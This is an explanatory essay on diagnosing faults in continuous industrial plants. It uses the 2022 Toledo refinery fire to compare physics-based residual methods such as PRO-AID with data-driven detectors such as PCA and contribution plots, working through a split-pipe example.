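# Explaining industrial faults to operators: physical models versus data-driven detectors

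## What a fault diagnosis has to tell an operator

Fault diagnosis is the task of noticing that something in a plant has gone wrong and working out what it is. It applies mainly to continuous plants, such as refineries, chemical works and power stations, where material and heat flow constantly between vessels and a disturbance in one place soon shows up in another. Automatic controllers make most of the minute-by-minute adjustments, but control-room staff still handle most of the response to abnormal events. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2003) described that response as largely manual and noted that a large plant may present staff with as many as 1,500 variables every few seconds. Diagnostic software reads the same sensors and tries to narrow down the possible faults.

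### The Toledo refinery, September 2022

On 20 September 2022 a vapour cloud caught fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the trouble to the evening before, in a drum where naphtha, a light flammable liquid, collects above a layer of water. During a maintenance outage that year the refinery had fitted the drum with a new water-level gauge. Water now spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 percent, a level the old gauge would have shown as 100, and nobody had told the operators. When one of them partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another unit, the reading climbed to 69 percent and stayed there. The level looked steady, but water was spilling into the naphtha outlet.

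The water travelled with the naphtha into a distillation tower, cooled its lower end and made liquid collect at the bottom. The plant used control loops, in which a sensor, a controller and a valve together hold one reading at its target, the setpoint. The tower's level loop opened a valve and sent the surplus to the next drum. That drum's loop then opened its own valve, from the usual 30 to 40 percent towards a peak of 56 percent. Flow and pressure rose in the heat exchangers beyond, and at about 3:20 a.m. a relief valve lifted. Every loop had worked as designed, and two vessels separated the first symptom that nobody could overlook from its cause.

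Control loops can also hide a fault altogether. Feedback controllers exist partly to compensate for abnormal variation, and *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) points out that this can mask the effects of certain faults. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) examines a simulated plant in which a cooling loop offsets a thermal disturbance by moving a valve, so the evidence of the disturbance is in the valve's movement.

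Conventional alarms are poorly suited to diagnosing faults because each one compares a single variable with a fixed limit. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework that sends alarms to operators or language-model agents, describes the usual rule. A high alarm with limit L and margin h switches on when the variable reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h, so that it does not flicker near the limit. If a control loop holds the variable at its setpoint despite a fault, the variable never reaches L and the alarm stays off. When an alarm does sound, it does not determine the remedy, which depends on the underlying condition of the process.

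At Toledo the relief valves lifted again after the morning shift change. The vibration broke a pipe connection, and operators shut down one unit and bypassed another. From about 7 a.m. the control console, normally staffed by one operator, was in an alarm flood. This is commonly defined as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, roughly the most that one person can analyse and act on. The flood lasted twelve hours almost without a pause, and the console received 3,712 alarms. At 5:41 p.m., with the naphtha drum overfilling, an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha into the same tower that the water had upset overnight. The tower, by then handling only gas, overflowed through an open bypass line into the drum that mixes fuel gas for the furnaces. That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. The call to the outside crew came at 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes. Two workers drained the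 drum as fast as they could, letting some of the liquid run onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46. Only at 7:04 did an operator realise where the naphtha was coming from and close the valve.

One alarm had pointed close to the source. It signalled high flow from the unit containing the tower to the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

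Better alarm design would have helped. Six alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 that arrived in the last 75 minutes, so filtering out repeats would have cut the total considerably. Industry targets were also too loose to expose the problem. The common standard accepts alarm floods for about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That is some seven hours a month, all of which can fall on one shift. The refinery's owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. But even with fewer alarms, the operator still has to infer the cause. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. That is hard to arrange when several faults can set off the same alarm.

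### Terms

A fault is an unpermitted change in a component, a sensor or an actuator (a device, such as a valve or pump, that acts on the process). Leaks, blockages and biased thermometers are all faults. A symptom is a change in an observable quantity from its normal behaviour that results from a fault. This follows the use of "symptom" in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the glossary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). Venkatasubramanian and colleagues instead call the abnormal reading itself the fault, and a failed pump that causes it the root cause.

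Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means working out which component or sensor is at fault. IFAC adds identification, which means determining the size of the fault and how it develops over time. Toledo's operators detected the fault without difficulty but did not isolate it until 7:04 p.m.

A detector can raise a false alarm when the plant is healthy or miss a real fault. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) measures both by sample, with the false alarm rate as the share of healthy samples on which the detector fires and the fault detection rate as the share of faulty samples on which it fires. A detector that checks the plant every three minutes and errs on only 1 percent of healthy samples still produces about five false alarms a day. With tighter limits, a detector catches faults sooner but also fires more often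 on noise.

### Who acts on a diagnosis

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes control-room operators as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying out the corrective action. In highly automated plants they may spend long stretches only watching, then become critical the moment an alarm sounds, with minutes to act. At Toledo, the fire started 36 minutes after the fuel gas drum's first high-level alarm, and in that time operators had to decide which valve to move and whether to shut the unit down.

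An operator can often make the plant safe before anyone knows the cause, provided that the diagnosis shows where the trouble enters. A maintenance engineer has hours or weeks to decide which part to repair, and whether to do it now or at the next planned outage. Naming the right component matters more than speed for the engineer, since a wrong name can waste the outage. Staff in a remote monitoring centre, who may follow many machines for months, decide whether a slow drift justifies a call to the site. If they raise too many false alarms, staff there will learn to ignore the calls.

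### Two families of method

Physics-based diagnosis uses equations that sensor readings should satisfy when nothing is wrong. For example, mass that enters a vessel must either leave it or accumulate there, and heat lost by one stream must be gained by another. Software checks the readings against these equations, and a mismatch, called a residual, narrows the fault to the sensors and equipment that the equation involves. PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory, works this way. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected it to a language model that answers operators' questions. This approach requires someone to write the equations and fit their parameters for each plant.

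A data-driven detector uses a statistical or machine-learning model trained on the plant's records, so nobody needs to write down the physics. The model learns what normal operation looks like or, where the records include labelled faults, what each fault looks like, and it raises an alarm when new readings depart from the pattern. Displays such as contribution plots can then rank the variables behind the alarm. Records of normal running are usually plentiful, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues observed that examples of faults are few and cover only parts of the abnormal range.

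Physical models and data-driven detectors overlap, since physical models need data to set their parameters and every learned detector contains a model of some kind. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues therefore sorted methods by whether their prior knowledge is "deep" knowledge of causes, which comes from first principles and can be qualitative or numerical, or "shallow" knowledge, which comes from past experience with the process.

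### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers usually test both physical models and data-driven detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000) explained in *Tennessee Eastman Process* that data from known faults in a real plant would be ideal, but none were public for any large chemical plant.

The Tennessee Eastman process makes two liquid products from four gaseous reactants in five linked units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. It has 41 measured variables and 12 that the controllers manipulate. *SensorSCAN* (2022) lists the 20 standard faults. Seven are step changes in a process variable, five are increases in random variation, one is a slow drift in the reaction kinetics and two are sticking valves. The other five are unknown, so the list can't be used to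 check a method's explanation of what caused them. Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn (2021), in *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems*, expanded the set to 28 faults of varying size in six operating modes.

Because the reactions give off heat and the process is unstable without control, researchers run it with its control loops closed, so the masking seen in real plants also appears in the simulation. One fault is a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. In the runs of *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018), the loops brought the separator temperature back to normal in about ten hours. The fault was still present, but anyone watching only that temperature would then have missed it. The 2019 study of Bayesian networks sorts the faults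 into those that the controllers absorb, those from which the plant partly recovers after an initial deviation, and those that need an operator.

The benchmark is a narrow test of explanation because its fifteen known faults include nothing like a recalibrated gauge or a valve that someone opened on purpose.

### What counts as an explanation

An operator who asks for an explanation may want different kinds of information. At Toledo, a list of the sensors behind the alarm would have included the fuel gas drum's level and the flow into it. Naming a failed component would not have helped at the end, because the last step involved an open valve rather than a broken part. An account of how the effect spread would have traced it from that valve through the tower and the bypass line to the drum. The operators might also have asked why the liquid could not have come from another gas stream feeding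 the drum, and what to check first. A system can identify the sensors without being able to answer the other questions.

Formal definitions cover only part of what a fault diagnosis has to tell an operator. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, define explainable agency as the ability of autonomous agents to "explain their decisions and the reasoning that produced their choices". They say such an agent should be able to explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it rejected, and report which actions it carried out, at whatever level of detail suits the listener. It should also be able to explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and to put all this in terms that people find familiar. Their example is a robot that returns from a military mission and answers a supervisor's questions.

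Dave and colleagues cite this definition and then write their own for diagnosis. They call a system explainable if operators can ask it arbitrary questions about a diagnosis and receive answers "grounded in physical models, sensor data, and logical reasoning". This shifts the focus from the agent's reasoning, which Langley and colleagues want explained, to the plant, which is mostly what an operator wants explained. The two explanations coincide only when the software reasons along the plant's own chains of cause and effect. The Argonne definition also requires physical models, so a purely data-driven tool fails it whatever its displays show. Only evidence can show whether such a tool can still give operators what they need.

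In 2003, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues listed ten properties they would like a diagnostic system to have. One is an "explanation facility" that shows how a fault originated and spread, and justifies both the causes the system proposes and those it leaves out, so that operators can weigh the advice against their own experience.

| Property | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Quick detection and diagnosis | A prompt response to malfunctions |
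| Isolability | The ability to tell different faults apart |
| Robustness | Gradual, not sudden, loss of performance under noise and uncertainty |
| Novelty identifiability | Recognition that a fault is new, without forcing it into a known class |
| Classification error estimate | An advance figure for how often the diagnosis will be wrong |
| Adaptability | The capacity to follow changes in equipment, raw material and output |
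| Explanation facility | An account of the fault's origin and spread, with reasons for and against each cause |
| Modelling requirements | As little modelling effort as possible |
| Storage and computation | A balance between fast calculation and memory |
| Multiple fault identifiability | Recognition of several faults at once, even when their effects interact |

According to the survey, no single method is likely to have all of these properties. Several of them conflict. Faster detection brings more false alarms. A system that separates faults sharply tends to cope badly with errors in its model. A shorter list of possible causes is easier to act on but more likely to omit the true cause.

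Explanation conflicts most directly with the aim of keeping modelling to a minimum. To explain a fault, a system must reason about cause and effect, and someone has to build those causal relations into it. This also makes the system harder to adapt, because a change to the plant can make the stored relations wrong. A model of the Toledo drum from before the 2022 outage would have treated a reading of 69 percent as safe, and would have reasoned correctly from that assumption to a wrong explanation of the morning's events. A detector trained on the old gauge's data would have made the same mistake about the reading, but it would not have offered an explanation.

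The field is split three ways on how to strike this balance. Advocates of physical models, including Dave and colleagues, hold that operators need to know causes and that equations describing the plant are the most reliable way to find them. Advocates of data-driven detectors hold that a model fitted to the plant's records can find faults in equipment that nobody has the time or knowledge to describe in equations, and can direct attention well enough for people to finish the diagnosis. Others would put learned models inside a structure that engineers supply. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* does this by combining a map of cause and effect with normal operating data, and its method outperformed purely data-driven techniques on the Tennessee Eastman faults.

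## The case for physical models: deriving symptoms from equations

The physical laws that govern a healthy plant also determine how each fault changes the readings. Software that derives each fault's symptoms from those laws can therefore show, with every diagnosis, why the fault produces them. Dave and colleagues contrast this with methods that explain a data-driven model by ranking its inputs, for example by correlation with the output. A ranking shows which readings were associated with the alarm, but not why a fault such as a leak would change them.

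The argument for physical models is older than the current software. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, distinguished between first principles and past experience, as Venkatasubramanian and colleagues later did. Past experience might be a rule of thumb that a certain symptom points to a certain component nine times in ten. Reasoning from first principles needs only a description of how a device is built and an observation that conflicts with how it should behave. De Kleer and Kurien, in *Fundamentals of Model-Based Diagnosis*, objected that rule-based programs require engineers to specify the faults, the symptoms and the links between them in advance, and that the result "does not generalize". Argonne's PRO-AID, which takes the first-principles approach, dates to the 1990s, according to Menser (2024) in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*.

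Rules must also run from cause to effect to explain a symptom. *Multiple fault diagnosis* gives the example of an engine troubleshooting rule that says if the engine knocks, the timing is bad. The rule may give the right answer, but it can't explain the knock, because knocking does not cause bad timing. A physical model stores the link from fault to symptom, and the software reasons backwards from the symptom to find the fault.

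Another advantage of physical models is that engineers need to model only correct behaviour. De Kleer and Williams (1987) showed in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* that a program can treat any departure from a component's normal rules as a fault, without a separate model of each way the component might fail. In principle, it can then locate a fault that has never happened before, for which a data-driven detector would have no examples.

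### From balance equations to residuals

Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, set out the equations behind PRO-AID. They break a system into standard components, such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, and write mass, energy and momentum balances. In steady operation nothing accumulates, so the mass and energy going in, including any heat added, equal what comes out. Pressure falls between inlet and outlet by an amount that depends on the flow w, for example c₀ + c₁w + c₂w². Fitting the constants to plant data avoids having to look up each component's design parameters.

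Software can check an equation only if it has a value for every quantity in it. In *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, Cordier, Dague and colleagues define an analytical redundancy relation as one that follows from the model and contains only observed variables. Engineers derive these relations by eliminating the variables that the sensors do not measure.

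A tank model from Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019), in *BRIDGE*, shows how. The level x rises with the inflow u and falls as liquid drains out, so dx/dt = a₁u − a₂√x, where a₁ and a₂ are known constants. The only other instrument reads y = √x. Since x = y², dx/dt equals 2y·dy/dt, and substituting this removes the level:

2y·dy/dt + a₂y − a₁u = 0

The left side is the residual. Apart from noise, it stays at zero as long as the tank's behavior matches the model. If the tank leaks at a rate q, the level falls faster than the equation predicts and the residual becomes −q.

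PRO-AID's published balances are simpler than this because they set the rates of change to zero. That suits slow degradation in a plant running steadily, which was Nguyen and colleagues' target, but it is less suitable for fast upsets, because a filling vessel violates the steady-state mass balance even when nothing is faulty.

Few plants have an instrument at every point where an equation needs a value. Nguyen and colleagues fill the gaps with virtual sensors. A type I virtual sensor replaces a missing instrument. For example, if meters measure the flow into a junction and the flow down one of its two branches, subtraction gives the flow down the other. A type II virtual sensor duplicates an existing reading, so that the software can evaluate the same equation again without that reading. Either kind can be wrong if a reading or component it depends on is faulty, so the software records every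 fault that could invalidate it. Uncertainty also accumulates in the calculation, and a residual that uses virtual sensors takes longer to reveal a fault at the same detection threshold.

### A split pipe

A small constructed example shows the whole method. A line splits into branches A and B, which rejoin downstream. One meter measures the total flow before the split, each branch has its own meter, and a gauge measures the pressure drop between the split and the point where the branches rejoin. In a healthy line the total is 100 kg/s, A carries 60, B carries 40 and the drop is 36 kPa. Both branches run between the same two points, so they share the same drop. Calibration shows that it equals 0.01 times the square of the flow in A, or 0.0225 times the square of the flow in B. This gives four residuals:

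- r1 = total − A − B
- r2 = drop − 0.01 A²
- r3 = drop − 0.0225 B²
- r4 = drop − 0.01 (total − B)²

The last of these repeats r2 with a type II virtual sensor, total − B, in place of meter A.

If meter A reads 5 too high, it shows 65. Then r1 = 100 − 65 − 40 = −5 and r2 = 36 − 42.25 = −6.25, while r3 and r4 stay at zero because they do not use meter A. A partial blockage in branch A changes the flows themselves. Suppose it cuts the flow in A to 54, so that B takes 46 and the pressure drop rises to 47.61. The flows still add up and the equation for branch B still holds, so r1 = r3 = 0. Branch A now needs more pressure than a clean pipe would, so r2 = r4 = 18.45. The table shows the results for every sensor and both blockages, with 1 for a non-zero residual and 0 for zero.

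| Fault | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-flow meter reads 5 too high | 5 | 0 | 0 | −6.25 | 1001 |
| Meter A reads 5 too high | −5 | −6.25 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |
| Meter B reads 5 too high | −5 | 0 | −9.56 | 5.75 | 1011 |
| Pressure gauge reads 5 too high | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0111 |
| Branch A partly blocked (A 54, B 46, drop 47.61) | 0 | 18.45 | 0 | 18.45 | 0101 |
| Branch B partly blocked (A 66, B 34, drop 43.56) | 0 | 0 | 17.55 | 0 | 0010 |

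All six signatures differ, so the four readings are enough to tell these faults apart.

The blockage in A also shows why advocates expect physical models to cope with faults that spread. Flow in B has risen by 15 percent, enough to set off a conventional high-flow alarm even though the pipe is healthy. Yet r3 is zero, because branch B still behaves like a clean pipe carrying 46 kg/s. Argonne National Laboratory claims on these grounds that PRO-AID's diagnoses are immune to disturbances that a fault sends through neighbouring equipment. The residuals also stay at zero when throughput changes in a system with clean pipes. At a total of 80 kg/s, the branches carry 48 and 32 kg/s, the drop is 23.04, and all four residuals are zero. A detector trained only on data at 100 kg/s could well raise an alarm.

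Equations r1, r2 and r3 already give six different patterns, so the duplicate equation, r4, serves only as a margin for error. Without it, a fault in meter A that failed to register in r2 would look exactly like a fault in the total-flow meter.

### From residuals to a diagnosis

Real residuals are never exactly zero, so the software needs a statistical test. The simplest is a limit on each sample. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) set it at 2.576 standard deviations in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*. A healthy residual with normally distributed noise exceeds that limit 1 percent of the time.

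Nguyen and colleagues use a generalized likelihood ratio test, which pools many samples. For each recent moment, the test measures how much better the data fit a shift that began then than no shift. If the n samples since that moment have an average of m, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the score is nm²/2σ². The software takes the highest score over all the starting points and treats the residual as non-zero if that score passes a threshold. Halving the size of the shift quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. For example, with σ = 1 and a threshold of 10, a shift of 1 takes about 20 samples to detect and a shift of 0.5 takes about 80.

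The software then checks each residual's dependency list, which contains the faults that can make that residual non-zero. The lists for the split pipe are as follows.

| Residual | Faults that can make it non-zero |
|---|---|
| r1 | Total-flow meter, meter A, meter B |
| r2 | Pressure gauge, meter A, blockage in A |
| r3 | Pressure gauge, meter B, blockage in B |
| r4 | Pressure gauge, total-flow meter, meter B, blockage in A |

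Suppose r2 and r4 are non-zero. At least one fault on each residual's list must be present, and the only single faults on both lists are a faulty pressure gauge and a blockage in A. This is backward inference, from symptoms to possible causes. A faulty gauge would also have made r3 non-zero, but r3 is still zero, so the software rules out the gauge and reports a blockage in A. Ruling out a candidate because an expected symptom is missing is called exoneration.

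The operator can now reason from the fault to its symptoms. If branch A is partly blocked, it should carry less, B should carry more, and the drop should rise. The readings confirm all three. Dave and colleagues say that operators naturally test a diagnosis this way, and that a diagnostic tool should give them the information they need to do it. The dependency lists already contain that information, which is what advocates mean when they say that the diagnosis carries its reasons.

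Exoneration is the weakest step in this reasoning. Cordier and colleagues point out that it is an assumption, not a logical consequence of the model. It holds only if every fault disturbs every residual that lists it and simultaneous faults never cancel out. In the split pipe, suppose meter A reads 5 too high and meter B reads 5 too low. Their errors cancel in r1, but the other three residuals are −6.25, 8.44 and −6.25. This gives the signature 0111, which the table assigns to a faulty pressure gauge, although that gauge is working perfectly. The signs show that the diagnosis is wrong, since a faulty gauge would move all three residuals in the same direction, but a signature of ones and zeros does not include the signs.

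The logical approach of Reiter and de Kleer avoids the assumption. De Kleer and Williams use a circuit in which three multipliers should each output 6. One adder sums the first and second multipliers and another sums the second and third, so both should output 12. Suppose the first adder outputs 10 and the second 12. A signature table attributes the error to the first adder, the first multiplier or both. It rules out the second multiplier because that multiplier also feeds the correct output. De Kleer and Williams keep the second multiplier as part of a possible double fault, because the second sum would still be 12 if it output 4 and the third multiplier output 8. Cordier and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same answers when they make the same assumptions.

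Keeping every combination produces long lists, so the software also needs to rank them. If each component in the circuit has a 1 percent chance of failure, independently of the others, de Kleer and Kurien calculate a probability of 0.478 that the first adder has failed and the same for the first multiplier. The probability that the second adder and second multiplier have both failed is 0.0048.

PRO-AID can also reason with probabilities, so a residual that stays at zero can make a fault less likely without ruling it out. Suppose each residual in the split pipe misses a fault on its list one time in ten and gives a false alarm one time in a hundred. If r1 and r4 are non-zero, the total-flow meter and meter B are each on both lists, but a fault in meter B should also have made r3 non-zero. The probability that r3 stays at zero is 0.99 if the total-flow meter is at fault and 0.10 if meter B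 is. If the two faults were equally likely beforehand, the total-flow meter is now 9.9 times as likely as meter B to be at fault.

False alarms do more harm than missed ones in this kind of reasoning. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that until a residual triggers, every fault remains possible, including the correct one. A false alarm rules the correct one out. If branch B is blocked, r3 alone should be non-zero. If noise also triggers r1, the only single fault that would explain both is a fault in meter B, and the operator has a logical reason to replace a good meter. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore set their limits to keep false alarms rare, and treat a residual within its limit as "no conclusion" instead of as evidence of health.

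### A leak that looks like a faulty meter

The split-pipe table covers only the faults someone thought to include. Suppose branch A leaks 5 kg/s between the split and meter A. The total is still 100, but only 95 continues through the branches, in the usual proportions of 57 and 38, with a drop of 32.49. Then r1 = 5, r2 and r3 are zero, and r4 = 32.49 − 0.01 × 62² = −5.95. The signature is 1001, the same as for a fault in the total-flow meter, and the signs also match.

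A faulty meter and a leak can produce identical readings. If a controller uses the total-flow meter to hold the flow at 100 and the meter starts to read 5 too high, the controller cuts the true flow to 95. The four instruments then show 100, 57, 38 and 32.49, exactly as they do for the leak, and no calculation on those readings can tell the two faults apart. If the table omits the leak, the software will diagnose a meter fault even when there is a leak, and its explanation will be complete and persuasive. If the table includes the leak, the software reports both candidates and someone has to inspect the equipment.

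The signs of the residuals separate some faults with the same signature. If the leak is just beyond meter A instead of before it, r1 stays at zero and r2 and r4 are both −5.95. A blockage in A has the same signature, 0101, but makes both residuals positive.

Otherwise the remedy is another instrument, and the equations show where to put it. A second total-flow meter before the split would read 100 if there is a leak and 95 if the controller is following a faulty meter. The same meter placed after the branches rejoin would read 95 in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two faults. *Process Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration* (Vilim, 2022) addresses the general problem of finding the cheapest set of sensors needed to diagnose a given list of faults.

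### Signed directed graphs

A signature identifies a fault, but a signed directed graph also shows how the fault's effects travelled. It needs only the direction of each effect, not its size. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another carries a plus sign if a rise in the first raises the second, or a minus sign if it lowers the second. Engineers can read the signs off the plant's equations, or supply them from experience where nobody has written the equations down. The software treats each reading as high, normal or low, and looks for a starting point from which the arrows lead to every abnormal reading with the right sign.

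A minus arrow runs from the blockage in branch A to the flow in A. Another minus arrow runs from the flow in A to the flow in B, because when the total is fixed, whatever cannot pass through A must go through B. A plus arrow runs from the flow in B to the pressure drop. The graph therefore predicts that the flow in A falls while the flow in B and the pressure drop rise, which matches the readings. An operator can also follow this path step by step as an explanation. A leak before meter A gives a different pattern, in which both branch flows and the pressure drop fall while the total stays the same.

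Dropping the numbers makes the graph ambiguous. A higher pressure drop pushes more liquid through A, so the graph also needs a plus arrow from the drop back to the flow in A. That arrow opposes the effect of the blockage, and the signs alone don't show which effect is larger. The equations show that the blockage's effect is larger, because the flow in A settles at 54, below its normal 60. Control loops create the same difficulty throughout a plant. Once a controller has returned a level to its setpoint, that node looks normal and the path appears to stop there, unless the graph also includes the position of the valve the controller moved. At Toledo, the disturbance passed through two such valves on its way to the relief valve.

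PRO-AID has a similar qualitative mode. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnosis of Fast-Acting Faults*, the software compares sensor trends with the steady state and uses the connections between components to relate those trends to faults. The test case was the system that maintains the water level in a pressurized-water reactor's coolant circuit.

### A biased thermocouple in a sodium loop

Dave and colleagues tested the residual method on working equipment, the purification loop of Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. The paper's abstract refers to "molten salt", but the loop holds liquid sodium. A cold trap cools the sodium to just above its freezing point so that impurities come out of solution. Before reaching the trap, the sodium passes through an economizer, a heat exchanger that transfers heat from it to the purified sodium leaving the trap. No instrument measures the sodium's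 temperature directly, so PRO-AID relies on thermocouples on the outside of the pipes.

About 500 seconds into the run, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple at the economizer's hot-side outlet, without changing the sodium itself. About a minute later, five of PRO-AID's six residuals for the economizer (r1, r2, r3, r5 and r6) had become non-zero. The delay came from the statistical test, which needs enough samples to rule out noise. PRO-AID diagnosed a fault in TC 117, and the language model put the result into words.

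Residual r4 isolated the fault because it was the only one that stayed at zero. The first residual, r1, checks that the heat lost by one stream equals the heat gained by the other, and r2 checks how well the economizer transfers heat. Both use all four thermocouples. The other residuals repeat the heat-transfer check with a virtual sensor in place of one thermocouple: TC 114 in r3, TC 119 in r5 and TC 116 in r6. Dave and colleagues do not list the sensors for r4, but the pattern leaves only TC 117 to replace. Residual r4 stayed at zero because it did not use the biased reading.

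The same pattern rules out the other candidates. A bias in TC 114 should have left r3 at zero and moved r4. Likewise, a bias in TC 116 or TC 119 should have left at zero a residual that moved, and moved one that stayed at zero. If the economizer had lost some of its ability to transfer heat, r4 should also have moved, because it contains the heat-transfer equation, and the heat balance in r1 should have held.

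The experiment shows that the mechanism works on real, noisy sensor data, but it tested something close to the easiest case. The fault was a sudden 10 °C error in a single instrument in an otherwise healthy loop, and the equations included a redundant calculation for that instrument. Dave and colleagues report no run with a slow drift, two simultaneous faults or a fault in the economizer itself.

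## The case for learning from data: detectors that need no equations

PRO-AID could isolate the biased thermocouple because engineers had already written balance equations for the economizer and fitted them to the loop. Advocates of data-driven detectors begin by pointing out that most plants have no such model. *Robust Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis For High-Dimensional Nonlinear Noisy Data* (2025) describes accurate models of large modern processes as difficult and time-consuming to build. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that better sensors now give plants vast amounts of operating data.

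Even where a formula exists, it may describe healthy equipment badly. Wind-turbine manufacturers publish a power curve, which gives the expected electrical output at each wind speed. According to *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), real output often differs from that curve, partly because nearby turbines disturb each other's wind. A detector that relied on the curve would raise alarms about healthy turbines. The study's detector instead learns what is normal for each turbine from its own records.

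A learned model of normal operation also needs no list of faults. The signature table for the split pipe did not include a leak, so the software would have attributed one to a faulty total-flow meter. A detector trained only on normal readings would also have raised an alarm, but without naming the wrong fault.

Advocates accept that an alarm alone is not enough. They argue that an explanation can come afterwards, from a ranking of the readings that contributed to the alarm, or from the detector itself, if engineers train it to name faults.

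### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a classical method for monitoring plants in this way. It finds the few patterns in which the readings normally rise and fall together, then checks whether new readings fit them. Suppose that over the past few months, changes in load have made the split pipe's readings vary around their normal values (flows of 100, 60 and 40 kg/s, and a pressure drop of 36 kPa), with standard deviations of 10, 6 and 4 kg/s for the flows and 7.2 kPa for the pressure drop.

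The software first scales each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A flow of 66 in branch A becomes 1, and so does a pressure drop of 43.2. Without this step, the reading with the largest numbers would dominate the result.

All four readings follow the load, so a single component captures nearly all of their variation. Its loadings, the weights of the readings, are all 0.5. The score t is 0.5 times the sum of the four scaled readings. The model's estimate of each scaled reading is 0.5t, which is the average of the four.

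Two statistics summarise each new set of readings:

- T² = t²/λ, where λ is the variance of the score in normal running (here 4)
- SPE = the sum of the squared differences between each scaled reading and its estimate

T² grows when the plant moves unusually far along its normal pattern, for example to a very high load. The squared prediction error, SPE, grows when the readings stop fitting the pattern. The limits for both come from healthy data. With one component, T² should be below 3.84 at least 95 percent of the time. If instrument noise is a tenth as large as the load swings, SPE should be below about 0.11 at least 99 percent of the time.

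At a load of 80 kg/s, T² is 3.80 and SPE is 0.03, so there is no alarm, and nobody had to tell the software how pressure depends on flow. But the model only approximates that relationship with a straight line. At 70 kg/s the pressure drop is 17.64, higher than a straight line predicts, and SPE rises to 0.15. This causes a false alarm on a clean pipe, where the physical residuals would all be zero.

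### Contributions and smearing

Once SPE crosses its limit, a contribution plot divides it among the readings. The previous section described two faults, meter A reading 5 kg/s too high and a partial blockage that cut the flow in branch A to 54. T² stays below 0.3 for both, so only SPE triggers the alarm, reaching 0.52 for the meter fault and 4.73 for the blockage.

| Reading | Bad meter A: difference from estimate | Share of SPE | Blocked branch A: difference from estimate | Share of SPE |
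|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow | −0.21 | 8% | −0.53 | 6% |
| Flow A | +0.63 | 75% | −1.53 | 49% |
| Flow B | −0.21 | 8% | +0.97 | 20% |
| Pressure drop | −0.21 | 8% | +1.08 | 25% |

Flow A has the tallest bar in both charts. An operator looking only at the ranking could not tell whether to recalibrate a meter or clear a pipe.

The chart for the bad meter also assigns about 8 percent of the error to each of three correct readings. The high reading in A raises the average of the four, so the estimates for the other three rise above their correct readings. Engineers call this smearing. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, demonstrated it with two temperatures and a pressure that normally moved together in an industrial batch process. They simulated a batch in which one temperature and the pressure jumped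 halfway through while the other temperature stayed on target. The healthy temperature also showed large residuals. Large residuals appeared in the first half of the batch too, before the jump, because the model had compressed the whole batch into two scores.

Calculating the residuals as the data arrived removed the errors in the first half, but not the smearing between variables. According to *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation*, smearing can hide faulty variables and highlight healthy ones.

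It can even reverse the ranking, as Alcala and Qin proved in 2008 in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*. They considered three sensors whose readings satisfy one linear relation in normal running. If the weights in that relation are 0.8, 0.48 and 0.36, the contributions to SPE are 64, 23 and 13 percent whichever sensor has failed. A fault in the third sensor therefore gives the first one the tallest bar, however large the error.

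### Telling a bad meter from a blocked pipe

The simplest reply is to keep the signs of the residuals. Westerhuis and colleagues point out that residuals in a continuous process need not be squared, and that unsquared residuals show whether a reading is too high or too low. For the blockage, A is low while B and the pressure drop are high. An engineer will recognise this as a pipe whose resistance has increased, diverting flow to its neighbour. For the bad meter, A is high and the other three are slightly low by the same amount, a pattern that matches no such change.

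Trends of the raw readings separate the two faults even more clearly, since they contain no smearing. The bad meter moves one of the four lines, and the blockage moves three. Westerhuis and colleagues recommend showing operators the trend of each suspect variable beside its normal behavior, partly because the comparison reassures them that the alarm is real. The comparison also distinguishes a slow drift from a sudden jump.

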